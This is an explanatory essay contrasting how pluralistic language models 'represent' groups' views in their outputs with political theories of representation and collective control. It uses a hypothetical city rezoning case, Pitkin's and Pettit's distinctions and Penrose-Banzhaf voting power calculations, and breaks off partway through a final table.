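# Representation in AI Outputs and Collective Control over Outcomes

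## What pluralistic AI models do, and what political representation means

Pluralistic alignment is a field of AI research that aims to build systems that reflect or serve many differing values rather than one average set. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text and write answers to questions. Political theorists have debated for much longer what it takes for one person or body to represent others. Researchers in both fields speak of "representing" a group, but they use the word in different senses. A reader who confuses the two may suppose that when a model represents a group's views, the group has gained some say over what happens.

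An imaginary city plans to rezone a district of detached houses to allow six-storey apartment blocks. The planning office asks a language model what residents think of the plan. According to its answer, shopkeepers mostly want the blocks as drawn, because they expect more customers; tenants want them only if the city caps the rents on some of the flats; and most homeowners want the district left alone. Every group would recognise its own position in the answer. The council reads the answer, which does not bind it, and approves the plan as drawn.

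The reply is an output, meaning what a model says or recommends. The apartment blocks are an outcome, meaning what someone decides and what then happens, whether or not a model's output played a part.

### How a language model comes by its values

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the internet. If an opinion appears often in that text, the model tends to produce it often. The developer then trains the model further so that it follows instructions and behaves as the developer wants. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank the model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these judgments. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers get high scores from the reward model.

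Developers also write down principles and rules, and can score a model against a rule such as "Do not offer financial advice." Some developers have asked members of the public to help write the principles.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that project managers, or the clients who order the ratings, often decide which values take priority, so the raters do not necessarily choose the values behind their ratings. Developers choose what data to collect, how to filter it, what goal to train towards and how to test the result. Ziems and colleagues write that most people who use the finished model have relatively little influence over its design.

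Disagreement can disappear at the rating stage. Suppose 100 people compare two answers about the rezoning, and 60 prefer the pro-building one. A reward model usually gives each answer a single score, and the pro-building answer gets the higher one. Further training pushes the language model towards higher scores, so it may end up giving the pro-building answer nearly every time instead of six times in ten. The only effect of the 40 people who disagreed is to narrow the gap between the two scores, which in the standard formula is the logarithm of the odds, here ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 people were undecided and each chose the pro-building answer 60% of the time, so the scores don't distinguish a lasting split between tenants and homeowners from shared uncertainty.

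Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object to this kind of training because it "treats human variation as noise instead of signal". They also compared models' answers, before and after alignment training, with people's survey answers. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is zero when two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as they diverge. For the larger of the two Llama 2 models they tested, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after alignment, and the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The distances for GPT-3 hardly changed, and on a personality questionnaire its answers came closer to people's after alignment, though the researchers could not confirm that the two versions they compared were the same model before and after alignment. All of these models are now old, so the figures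 illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about current systems.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can be pluralistic. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies all three to a hypothetical question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The housing plan works equally well as an example. Suppose 45% of residents want the blocks built as planned, 35% want them only if rents are capped, and 20% want no change.

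Overton pluralism means giving the range of reasonable answers to a question in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Formally, each question x has a window W(x), the set of all reasonable answers, and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The planning office received an Overton-pluralistic reply to the housing question, which set out all three positions.

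Someone still has to decide how much support a view needs to fall inside the window. If 4% of residents want the city to buy the land for a park, a 5% cut-off removes their view from the reply. A very low cut-off risks false balance, where a fringe view takes up as much room as a popular one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model could state how much support each answer has. Wu and Bodhwani would score such a reply on coverage, the share of people's actual positions that the model includes, and validity, the share of the model's listed positions that people actually hold. If residents hold four positions and the model lists five, only three of them real, coverage is 3/4 and validity is 3/5. Adding invented views to the list lowers validity without improving coverage.

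A model has steerable pluralism if it can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective. The user supplies an attribute along with the question, such as a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and the model's answer must be consistent with it. A planning officer might ask for the view of homeowners in the district, and the danger is that the model caricatures them. Suppose 20% of homeowners want the blocks as drawn, 30% want them with capped rents and 50% want no change. Suppose also that the model opposes the plan every time it is told to answer as a homeowner. One common measure of the error, total variation distance, adds up the gaps between the two sets of shares and halves the sum. An unsteered model that matched the whole city would be 0.3 away from the homeowners, while the steered model is 0.5 away. Steering moved the answers in the expected direction but made them a less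 accurate description of homeowners, which is why Wu and Bodhwani insist on comparing a steered model with evidence from the group itself. A developer must also decide which perspectives users may call up, and hateful ones are the obvious difficulty.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer in proportion to the share of a population that holds it. If the planning office asked the model the housing question 100 times, for a single answer each time, about 45 answers would favour the blocks as drawn, 35 would favour capped rents and 20 would oppose any change. This is useful to researchers who want to simulate a survey, but poorly suited to an official who asks only once and gets one opinion, picked as if at random.

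The definition also requires a population to match. For the housing plan, it could be the district, the whole city, or the people who would move into the new flats, and each choice gives a different correct answer. Even a perfect match with the whole population can hide errors about groups within it. If there are equal numbers of tenants and homeowners, and 80% of tenants and 20% of homeowners favour building, a model that swapped the two figures would still give the correct overall figure of 50%, but it would be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Wu and Bodhwani use this arithmetic to argue that anyone who claims a model is pluralistic should name the people whose views it is judged against.

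### Pitkin's four views of representation

Political theorists usually start with *The Concept of Representation* (1967), in which the American theorist Hanna Pitkin studied how people use the word and what each use implies. Her broadest definition of representing is making present something that is not literally there. She distinguished four views of what that involves, three of which have their own idea of a good representative, while the fourth has none.

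Formalistic representation concerns the institutional arrangements that make someone a representative, and its two sides are authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is the act by which people give someone the right to decide for them, as when voters in a ward elect a councillor. Accountability is people's ability to demand reasons from a decision-maker and to sanction or replace it, as when the same voters question the councillor at a public meeting and vote her out at the next election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes that this view contains no standard for how well a representative behaves. One can assess only whether she holds the office legitimately and whether anyone can punish her.

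Decision-makers can give reasons without facing sanctions. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites the written opinions of the United States Supreme Court as a pure case of one-way explanation to the public.

Symbolic representation depends on the feelings that a representative evokes. Pitkin's example is a flag, which stands for a nation without resembling it or doing anything on its behalf. A symbol represents people if they accept it as their symbol, so a ceremonial president can represent a nation in this sense while having almost no power.

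Descriptive representation means standing for people by resembling them. A legislature is descriptively representative to the extent that its members resemble the public in sex, class, ethnicity, occupation or some other respect. For example, women would hold about half the seats in a country where they are half the population. *Women's Good Political Representation* (Celis and Childs, 2023) reports that Pitkin thought this view draws attention to who is present in an institution and away from what they do there. She added that people can hold representatives to account for their actions but not for what they are.

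Pitkin took substantive representation to be the heart of the concept of representation. *An Integrated Model of Women's Representation* (Schwindt-Bayer and Mishler, 2005) quotes her definition: "acting in the interests of the represented in a manner responsive to them". A legislature represents parents substantively when it passes a childcare law because they pressed for one, and the law meets their needs. The definition requires both serving people's interests and being responsive to them. A benevolent dictator who provides for everyone's basic needs meets the first condition, but Pitkin denied that this alone makes him their representative.

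Schwindt-Bayer and Mishler read her as saying that an institution must reach some minimum on all four counts to be representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats her position as less settled, since she never explains how the four views fit together and sometimes stresses the conflicts between them.

In these terms, the planning office's model comes closest to descriptive representation. The likeness lies in the text, which matches what residents think, while the model itself shares none of their circumstances. Residents did not authorise it, and they have no means of sanctioning or replacing it. (The philosopher Philip Pettit draws a related line between a representative who is like a group and one whom the group can direct.)

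### The chain from wishes to outcome

Political scientists often picture democratic government as a series of links. Powell (2004), in *The Quality of Democracy*, traces a "chain of responsiveness" that runs from citizens' preferences through their votes and the choice of policymakers to the policies themselves. Something can go wrong at every stage: a government may control what voters know, a party may campaign on one programme and carry out another, officials may take bribes. When a city consults a language model, the chain has different links:

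wishes → data → model → output → reader → decision → enforcement

| Link | In the housing case | How a group's wishes can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes | Tenants want capped rents on some of the flats | Some tenants have not heard of the plan |
| Data | Survey answers, letters to the council and online posts | Tenants who work nights miss the survey |
| Model | The trained system that the planning office consults | Training towards an average drowns out the smaller group |
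| Output | The written account of residents' positions | The account leaves out capped rents |
| Reader | The planning officer and the councillors | The officer passes on a one-line summary |
| Decision | The council's vote | The council understands the tenants and votes for the plan as drawn |
| Enforcement | Building permits and rent inspections | The permit includes a rent cap and nobody checks the rents |

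Researchers in pluralistic alignment work on the early links. They collect views from more kinds of people, train models to preserve the differences between them, and check the output against what people think. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both a form of pluralism and the people whose views would serve as the test. Some papers pursued more than one target, for a total of 38: 4 for Overton pluralism, 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional. For every target, a model succeeds if its output matches human views well. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs, and treat the second as a choice that someone has to make openly.

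A model could therefore meet all three definitions and the tenants could still lose every council vote, even when their view was the most popular in the city. Whether they have any power depends on the links from the reader onwards. Leverage is how far a decision would change if a group's wishes changed. Control is leverage that the group can use in a direction it chooses and that the decision-maker cannot withdraw at will. In the housing case the tenants have neither, because the council would have approved the same plan whatever they told the survey.

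## Arguments that speaking for a group differs from being controlled by it

The planning office's model described the tenants accurately, but the council approved the plan they opposed. Pitkin's book offers a more general explanation than a fault in the council or the summary. She argued that likeness, taken alone, informs people about a group, which is different from acting for it. She was writing about parliaments and criticizing the case for proportional representation, in which parties get seats in line with their share of the vote.

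### Pitkin's argument about likeness

Supporters of proportional representation wanted voters to elect a parliament that resembled the country as exactly as possible. Their favourite comparison was to a map, which Pitkin traces to a 1789 speech by the French politician Mirabeau. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes the passages where she works out what supporters must accept if they use this comparison.

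If an assembly represents a country the way a map represents a landscape, a good representative gives accurate information about the people represented, and nobody can represent people who have no opinion to report. Accuracy does not depend on permission. A surveyor can draw a correct map of a valley even if its inhabitants have never heard of her and have no means of dismissing her. Representation as likeness therefore, in Pitkin's words, "entails neither authorization nor accountability", which belong to acting on someone's behalf. She thought this explained why theorists of likeness so often say that an assembly's job is to talk and not to govern.

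If representing a people means reporting its opinions, then what the legislature does with those opinions afterwards doesn't affect how well it represented the people. The planning office's model would have represented the tenants just as well if the council had capped the rents. The theory also leaves no room for leadership, because a councillor who devises a compromise that no resident had thought of has failed to mirror the residents' opinions.

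A defender of likeness could point out that members of a parliament vote as well as report, but the constitution gives them the vote. An assembly with the same members but no legal powers would resemble the country just as closely. The defender could also reply that drawing a map involves power, because someone decides which features to include. Pitkin accepted that neither a map nor an assembly can correspond perfectly to what it represents. But residents who complain that the map leaves them out are asking for authority over the mapmaker, and an accurate map does not give them that.

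In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, the political theorist Thomas Fossen shows that acting for someone and portraying someone differ even in their grammar. He compares two sentences about a trial. In one, a lawyer represents her client before the court. In the other, the lawyer's closing statement represents her client as an innocent bystander. Acting for someone relates two parties, x and y, while portraying someone relates three things, because x represents y as z. A newspaper could also portray the defendant as an innocent bystander without becoming his lawyer. Similarly, the planning office's model portrayed the tenants as people who want capped rents, but this did not make anyone their representative.

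A representative's right to speak for a group and her description of it can be challenged separately. Fossen imagines a spokesperson for retired people who says in a public debate that the elderly deserve their pensions and that the government should not raise the retirement age. An opponent might ask what entitles her to speak for the elderly, or might accept her role and dispute her description of them. Making a model more accurate answers only the second objection. Fossen also counts disputing such portrayals and holding representatives to account as things that constituents do for themselves. Tenants who object to the model's reply are acting as a constituency, though the council may ignore them too.

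### OpenAI's call for democratic inputs, and the case for organised publics

Farrell applies Pitkin's argument to a 2023 call in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, invited teams to design a "democratic process" for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Its sample questions included how a model should present disputed views, and whether it should by default reflect the median person in the world, the user's country or the user's demographic group. OpenAI wanted a broadly representative group of people to exchange opinions, deliberate and decide on an outcome. It said the first experiments were not meant to be binding, at least for the time being.

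A minipublic is a small group chosen to resemble a population. Farrell points out that the public has delegated nothing to it. Its members do not report back, cannot make a binding decision, and have probably disbanded before anyone outside the group learns their conclusions. He also looks at which questions a company hands over. OpenAI asked about matters that developers find awkward, such as when a model should criticise a public figure, but not about who should decide on the release of new models or who should get the money.

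Farrell attributes this to engineers' habits of thought rather than bad faith, though he calls his explanation highly speculative. He suggests that engineers, who spend their working lives building imperfect but usable summaries of larger things, see a minipublic as another such summary, and improving it as the kind of technical problem they know how to solve. A company with more cynical motives may like the same arrangement because it can set aside any conclusion it finds inconvenient.

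Farrell's criticism concerns the word "democratic", so it still applies even if advice is often worth having and OpenAI was open about the limits. An advisory panel may improve a company's decisions, but the public cannot use it to overrule the company.

Farrell and his co-author, the political scientist Hahrie Han, see democracy largely as organised groups competing for power and resources. They think its achievement is to keep that competition peaceful. Losers keep accepting the results as long as they have some chance of winning later. People also form many of their political preferences inside families, churches, unions and parties, so a survey of individuals records opinions that are still forming. Farrell and Han therefore care most about enduring publics, a term from the American philosopher John Dewey. Such a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and act together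 on it over time.

One of Farrell and Han's examples is the public that formed around a rule for allocating donated kidneys. Another is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota whose members include a coalition of 46 Islamic centres and community organisations, a network of 500 child-care centres, churches, and rural white working-class people. When the United States Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the group were furious, while the Muslim coalition and some rural members supported the ruling. Their leaders negotiated and stayed together, and in 2023 ISAIAH's wider coalition helped pass a large package of social legislation with a one-vote majority in the state senate. Farrell and Han credit years of regular meetings, including four hours every other Monday for the organisers, in which the groups had practised bargaining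 with one another.

A perfect survey of ISAIAH's members in 2022 would have shown that they were split over abortion, but not that they were willing to stay allied anyway, because they reached that decision only by meeting. An organised group can also do things that a sample cannot, such as withholding votes from a senator or returning the following year with the same demand.

The example illustrates the argument better than it supports it, because it is a single success described by the group's former executive director. Farrell and Han concede that organised publics can do great harm, and mention the associations in Weimar Germany that helped the Nazis rise. They also say that they have exaggerated the contrast with minipublics. Some people are also much easier to organise than others. Homeowners in the rezoning district probably have an association already, whereas tenants who work nights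 and move every year may have none. A random draw would at least give those tenants the same chance of a seat as everyone else.

### Likeness and direction

Pettit makes Pitkin's point more precise by distinguishing indicative from responsive representation according to what causes the representative's views to match the group's. Suppose the city sets up a committee to settle the details of the rezoning and fills twelve seats with tenants drawn at random from the register of tenancies. If nine of the twelve want capped rents, that is evidence that most tenants do. The nine hold this view because their flats and rents are similar to other tenants', not because other tenants told them what to think. This is indicative representation.

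Alternatively, the tenants' association could send delegates, instruct them to hold out for capped rents, and recall any who give way. This would be responsive representation, because the delegates' position would follow from the association's decision. If the association changed its mind, the delegates would argue for something else, while the twelve people drawn by lot would carry on as before and become worse evidence of what tenants think.

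A distributionally pluralistic model, which gives each answer as often as the population holds it, provides indicative representation between rounds of training. Its answers are evidence of what residents thought when they were surveyed. The model resembles a responsive one because residents' survey answers shaped its output during training, but its parameters stay fixed once training ends. If half the tenants change their minds the next day, the model keeps giving the old proportions, just as the random sample would.

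Suppose the supplier now retrains the model every month on a new survey, so that its output follows the tenants' opinions with a delay of a few weeks. This makes the model more responsive in the causal sense. Pettit's idea of responsive representation also requires that the group be able to direct its representative. A change in the tenants' opinions changes the output, but the supplier still decides whether to run the next survey, whom to ask and which options to offer. Monthly retraining would amount to direction only if the tenants could insist on it, for example through a contract that let them demand a new survey or suspend the model's use.

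Tenants who could dictate every word of the model's reply would control only that reply, and would still depend on the council to act on it. By contrast, a group that instructs a delegate with a vote on a decision-making committee changes the outcome whenever her vote is decisive.

### The benevolent ruler

For most current systems, it is reasonably accurate to say that descriptive representation, in Pitkin's sense, concerns what a model says, although a body that resembles the public can also hold power. But it is wrong to equate Pitkin's substantive representation with control over what happens.

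Pitkin's benevolent dictator serves his subjects well without responding to them. Suppose he starts to hold a poll every month and does whatever the majority asks. His decisions now serve people's interests and respond to their wishes, and the majority has leverage. But the majority still lacks control, because he can cancel the polls whenever he likes and his subjects have no way to bring them back.

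Someone who cares only about results may ask what these subjects lack. One answer is security, because a government that depends on one man's goodwill can change overnight. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, give another answer, which concerns standing. Some people will always have more influence than others, since someone has to hold office. Democratic procedures still affirm that citizens are equals, by placing every use of political power under a mechanism to which each citizen has a right to contribute equally. Lazar and Manuali see this shared control as part of what it means to authorise officials and hold them to account. It also gives citizens a power of their own to set against the power of those who act for them, an idea the paper credits to Pettit. Subjects whose ruler chooses to poll them are not his equals, because he grants the poll as a favour and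 they have no right to it.

Control therefore needs authorisation and accountability, the formal arrangements that Pitkin treated separately from substantive representation. These arrangements do not guarantee good results. In the reverse of the ruler's case, a ward can elect a councillor, keep firm control over her, and use that control to demand a policy that makes its own residents poorer.

The ruler also resembles a conscientious AI developer. A company might survey its users every quarter, adjust its model to match what they say, and be sincere in its commitment to them. The users would influence the model's behaviour for as long as the company kept this up.

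### Recent versions of the argument in AI research

Three papers from 2026 apply a similar distinction to AI. The urban researcher Rashid Mushkani states it most directly in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026). Mushkani separates outcome pluralism, in which a system produces or approximates diverse outputs, from procedural pluralism, in which the people affected have standing over the categories, evidence, aggregation methods and later revisions. All three forms of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues defined fall under outcome pluralism.

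Mushkani's main worry is that a system can represent every view faithfully within categories that the people affected had no chance to question. The housing survey offered only three options, so even if a model reproduced the answers exactly, tenants who think the city should own the land would not appear in the figures, because none of the options matched their view. Mushkani calls this "ontological flattening", which means turning a contested idea into a fixed technical category and then treating the category as neutral. He accepts that every model has to simplify, but he argues that simplification becomes flattening when it erases known disagreement and those affected cannot contest or revise it.

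He illustrates the problem with his own earlier projects. In one, 30 community organisations took part in a two-year process to make an image generator depict more inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety, comfort and accessibility. The researchers then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority votes to identify preferred and rejected images for training. People favoured the retrained model's images more often than the original's. They also frequently marked a comparison as neutral, which might have meant that the images were equally good, that the picture showed too little, or that the criteria conflicted. Training only on preferred and rejected images discards those differences. In another project, a model learned from ratings of 60 locations on 20 streets and then scored about 45,000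 street images for inclusivity. Participants had connected inclusivity with acceptance and belonging as well as with access and safety, but photographs mostly show a street's appearance, so the scores could come to reflect how attractive it looks.

These projects show how participation can be extensive at the start and fade later, but not that procedural pluralism produces better systems. Mushkani reused results he and his colleagues had already reported, chose the cases because they suited the theme, and says nobody has yet tested whether his proposed audit improves anything.

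The most useful part of his paper for judging control is its six distinctions between rights that organisers often lump together as "participation". The table below lists them and applies each to the planning office's model.

| Right | What participants can do | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Speak | Tenants comment on the survey questions |
| Co-design | Influence the categories or the way of working | Tenants help to write the list of options |
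| Delegated authority | Take a defined decision themselves | Tenants decide which groups the model describes separately |
| Veto or pause | Stop a release or a use under stated conditions | Tenants suspend the model if it leaves out a group |
| Appeal | Oblige a named decision-maker to respond | The planning director must answer an objection to the reply |
| Binding review | Hold up a decision until a set review is complete | The council cannot vote until a panel has checked the reply |

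A developer that offers consultation and calls it shared governance has confused the top row of the table with the rows below it. The table also shows a limit of procedural pluralism itself. Mushkani defines standing as the ability to influence, contest or veto decisions about a system, so the tenants could use every right in the table to perfect the model and the council could still approve the same plan. Binding review comes closest to giving them control over the outcome, but in this example it can only delay the vote.

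The philosopher Travis LaCroix reaches a similar conclusion through economics, where a principal is someone who delegates a task and an agent is whoever carries it out, as when a shareholder relies on a manager. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats the AI system as the agent and describes three axes along which problems can arise between it and its principals. On the objectives axis, the system may pursue a poor proxy for what people want. On the information axis, people may be unable to check what the system does. On the principals axis, several principals may want different things. A system can do well on two of these axes and badly on the third.

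Predictive policing is his running example. A police force wants less crime, but no one can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests. Arrests partly reflect where officers have patrolled, so the software sends more officers to districts they already patrol heavily, and the extra arrests appear to confirm its forecasts. Even if engineers fixed the data and published the code, the system could still fail on the principals axis by serving the police department at the expense of the residents, who have the least opportunity to correct it.

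LaCroix divides the principals into "shareholders", who build, deploy, regulate, use or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. The labels are unusual, since an ordinary chatbot user counts as a shareholder. He argues that misalignment matters most where the two groups are distinct, and that a model can fit the aims of one group while failing the other. He judges a system by asking who chose its objective, who had no part in the choice, who can inspect the result, and who has the authority to contest its deployment. These questions remain open even if more people's preferences are added to the training data.

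LaCroix also considers a rival view, which he attributes to the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling. People who disagree about values may still agree on a fair procedure, and a system produced by one might count as aligned. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure can settle who has authority without solving the other two problems. Stakeholders might vote on an objective that engineers can only approximate, and then have no way to tell how far the system departs from it. He adds that differences in expertise and access give some participants more influence in any real process. This shows that a fair process is not enough, but not that a group could have control without one. LaCroix is less helpful on how much power each remedy gives people. He lists both public consultation and democratic oversight as ways to widen the circle of principals, although consultation in Mushkani's sense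 gives people only a chance to speak.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where objectives conflict, legitimate stakeholders disagree or important information is missing. Its list of technical goals separates pluralistic alignment from collective and democratic alignment. It treats pluralistic alignment as the representational part of dealing with disagreement, in which a model preserves several reasonable positions. It lists collective and democratic alignment separately because some decisions must produce a single outcome. A company can run only one shared safety policy at a time, however many views its model can express. The test for such decisions is whether affected communities have procedural authority over what developers measure, how they combine conflicting views, and when a binding rule is justified.

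Their experiment concerns models' answers, not anyone's authority. They put 91 difficult prompts to four models and judged that only 13.7% of the 364 responses recognised the difficulty and handled it properly. The prompts were synthetic, and the researchers present the result as demonstrating a gap in testing. But they also give a reason why output matters to people who care mainly about control. If a model hides a disagreement behind a confident answer, nobody refers the case to the body with authority to settle it. For example, a council that reads "residents support the plan" has no reason to call a public hearing.

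### Presence, trust and selection by lot

Some of the strongest replies to Pitkin come from theorists who share her concern with what representatives do. Mansbridge argued in 1999 that representatives who resemble their constituents can act better for them under particular conditions. One is a history of distrust between groups, where people speak more freely to a representative who has lived as they have. Another is when interests are "uncrystallised", meaning that they have not yet become positions on the political agenda. Mansbridge's example is Carol Moseley Braun, who was the only Black member of the United States Senate in 1993. When the Senate considered renewing a patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag, an issue that had played no part in her election, Moseley Braun spoke against it so forcefully that the Senate reversed an earlier vote.

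No opinion survey would have done that, because nobody had thought to ask the question. The British political theorist Anne Phillips makes a related argument in *The Politics of Presence* (1995). Parties offer voters bundles of policies, and every bundle may leave out the concerns of an excluded group. Members of that group therefore need to be present when others draw up the options, and independent enough to press for things that no party has promised.

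Both arguments weaken the claim that resemblance only supplies information, but they do not carry over easily to a language model. Moseley Braun noticed something others had missed, chose to object, and held a seat that let her do so. A model that answers a planning officer's question has no seat, and it has learned from records in which uncrystallised interests are, almost by definition, faint or absent. Tenants might confide in a councillor who rents her home because they expect her to understand and to fight for them, but a model that matches their survey answers gives them no such grounds for trust. Mansbridge herself warned that likeness can lull voters into thinking that someone is defending their interests when nobody is.

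The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that ordinary citizens chosen at random could take over much of the work of elected legislators. Everyone would have an equal chance of serving, and a varied group would bring more knowledge to a problem than a body of professional politicians. On this view, minipublics (panels of randomly selected citizens) look weak because governments have kept them advisory. If they could make law, a body that resembles the people would govern.

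The argument is stronger than Pitkin's contrast between talking and governing suggests, because a randomly selected body with the power to decide gives the population influence over decisions. Suppose 100 residents, drawn at random, decide the rezoning by majority vote, and all vote according to the opinions they already hold. If 45% of the city favours the plan, the chance that at least 51 members vote for it is about 13%. If support rises to 60% before the draw, the chance rises to about 97%. The decision therefore depends heavily on what the public wants, even though no one has instructed the members.

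That dependence ends with the draw. Residents who change their minds a week later have no control over the hundred members, whose own views may change during deliberation while everyone else's stay the same. Defenders see this change as a merit because it suggests what the public would think if it had time to study the question. Residents who disagree with the result still need some way to challenge it. Landemore accepts this, and would give citizens outside the assembly the right to put forward proposals and to force a referendum. The assembly would then resemble the public because of the draw and get its power from the law, and the rest of the public could overrule it by referendum.

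### Language models in formal and informal politics

If a random sample of the population could govern once it had the power, one might ask why an accurate model of the population could not. Lazar and Manuali describe a step in this direction, a project that trained language models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individual citizens' political preferences, so that each model could eventually stand in for a person in a collective decision. They grant that a good enough proxy might be more faithful than elected politicians, who often represent their voters poorly, and they think the experiment is worth running.

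Their objections apply even if the proxies make no mistakes. A proxy built from last month's survey treats a citizen's opinions as settled, but she may change her mind after arguing with her neighbours. Repeated surveys could keep the proxy up to date, but they could not give her the experience of being persuaded by someone else's reasons. She also can't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to software. And someone has to choose a rule for combining the proxies' votes, which again raises the question of why the losers should accept the result.

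Lazar and Manuali make that last point most forcefully about systems that write a consensus statement from many people's opinions. In one project, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally well. Lazar and Manuali suspect that agreement would be harder to find on higher-stakes questions, and that some of the statements may be vague enough to conceal a conflict. Someone who loses a majority vote can check the count, but someone who loses because a language model composed one statement instead of another can't inspect how it got there or rule out that someone manipulated it. A second run might also produce a different statement. This opacity would matter even if the statement were excellent, because democratic procedures are partly meant to give the losing side a reason to accept defeat.

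They are more sympathetic to using models to summarise public consultations, which could help officials absorb thousands of submissions. They cite a test in which models summarised comments to an American government agency and often introduced small but significant changes of meaning. Their evidence of errors is partly dated, since they surveyed the field in mid-2024 and models have improved a great deal. They also worry that summaries favour what many people say and miss the few who warn of serious harm. Better models may reduce both problems. But people cannot hold even an accurate model to account for a bad summary as they can a civil servant, although a city could make officials answer for every summary they rely on.

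They conclude that language models should stay well clear of formal democratic decisions but could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account. They allow that equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses force than when someone sets a chatbot's conversational manners. Rezoning a district is closer to the first case. On their view, the tenants would do better to use a model themselves than to have the planning office use one to describe them. The model could explain the rezoning file, help them find other tenants with the same worry, and draft questions for the next public meeting, where the councillors would have to answer in person before standing for re-election.

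## How to measure a group's leverage over a decision

A group has leverage over a decision if some change in what the group wants would change the decision while everything else stayed fixed, including the other groups' wishes, the voting rules and the people in office. This counterfactual test is more reliable than checking whether the group got what it wanted. Tenants who organise, question their councillors and vote might get the plan they want only because the council wanted it too. In symbols, let d(a, b, c) be the decision when groups A, B and C want a, b and c. Group A has leverage if d(a′, b, c) differs from d(a, b, c) for some other wish a′. By this test, the tenants in the rezoning case had no leverage.

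A representation score measures the share of a model's outputs that voice a group's view, or how closely the outputs match the group's opinions, rather than the group's leverage over a decision. Anyone can calculate it from the outputs and a survey, without knowing who makes the decision or how. Two cities with the same residents and the same model would get the same score, even if one put a rezoning to a binding referendum and officials in the other filed the model's report without reading it.

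How often a group gets its way is also a poor measure of its leverage. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, point out that a voter whose vote never matters still ends up on the winning side half the time if everyone votes at random. If homeowners nearly always agree with tenants, and the tenants decide every vote, the homeowners will nearly always get their way without affecting the outcome. Studies of whether policy follows public opinion have the same problem.

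### The Penrose-Banzhaf measure

The test can mislead because it covers only one situation at a time. If three groups of equal size all support a plan and two are enough to pass it, no single group could have stopped it by changing its mind, but the groups still have power. It makes more sense to consider every situation that could arise and count those in which a group could change the outcome.

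Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed a way to do this in 1946, and the American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work. Their measure applies to yes-or-no votes in which extra support can never hurt a proposal. To find a group's power, list every combination of the other groups that might vote yes, including the case where none of them does. Then count the combinations that lose without the group and win with it. With n groups in total there are 2^(n−1) combinations of the others, so:

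power of a group = combinations it turns from losing to winning ÷ 2^(n−1)

Power ranges from 0, for a group whose vote never matters, to 1, for a group that decides every vote alone. Penrose also derived this number from how often a group wins. If r is the share of all possible votes in which the group is on the winning side, its power is 2r − 1, so a group that wins half the time by luck alone has a power of 0.

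Felsenthal and Machover describe how to price a member's voting power. Suppose an investor will gain £1 million if a council passes a measure and lose £1 million if it fails. She knows the voting rule but nothing about the members' opinions. If one member offers to sell her his vote, she should pay at most his voting power multiplied by £1 million.

### One model under several voting rules

Suppose a city's residents are 60% tenants, 30% homeowners and 10% shopkeepers, and each group votes as a bloc. Out of 100 answers about a rezoning, a model gives the tenants' view in 60, the homeowners' in 30 and the shopkeepers' in 10. The model has perfect distributional pluralism because its answers match each group's share of the population.

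In the next case, the residents decide the plan themselves, and each bloc's vote counts in proportion to its size. The table shows when the tenants' vote changes the outcome if a proposal needs more than half the vote, at least two-thirds, or at least 75%.

| Others voting yes | Total without tenants | Total with tenants | Simple majority | Two-thirds | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 60% | Decisive | No | No |
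| Homeowners | 30% | 90% | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive |
| Shopkeepers | 10% | 70% | Decisive | Decisive | No |
| Both | 40% | 100% | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive |

The tenants' power is therefore 1 under simple majority, 3/4 under the two-thirds rule and 1/2 under the 75% rule.

Homeowners never change the result under simple majority, because the tenants decide it alone. Under the two-thirds rule, homeowners change the result in one of the four combinations of the other two groups' votes. This happens when the tenants vote yes and the shopkeepers vote no, because the homeowners then raise the total from 60% to 90%. If the shopkeepers also vote yes, the proposal already has 70% and passes without the homeowners. Shopkeepers have the same power under this rule, because their 10% is enough to raise the tenants' 60% to 70%. Under the 75% rule, shopkeepers never change the result, because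 they and the tenants together fall short. Homeowners change it whenever the tenants vote yes, which is half of the combinations.

| Rule | Model's outputs | Tenants (A) | Homeowners (B) | Shopkeepers (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs are advisory | 60 / 30 / 10 | None assured | None assured | None assured |
| Simple majority | 60 / 30 / 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-thirds | 60 / 30 / 10 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
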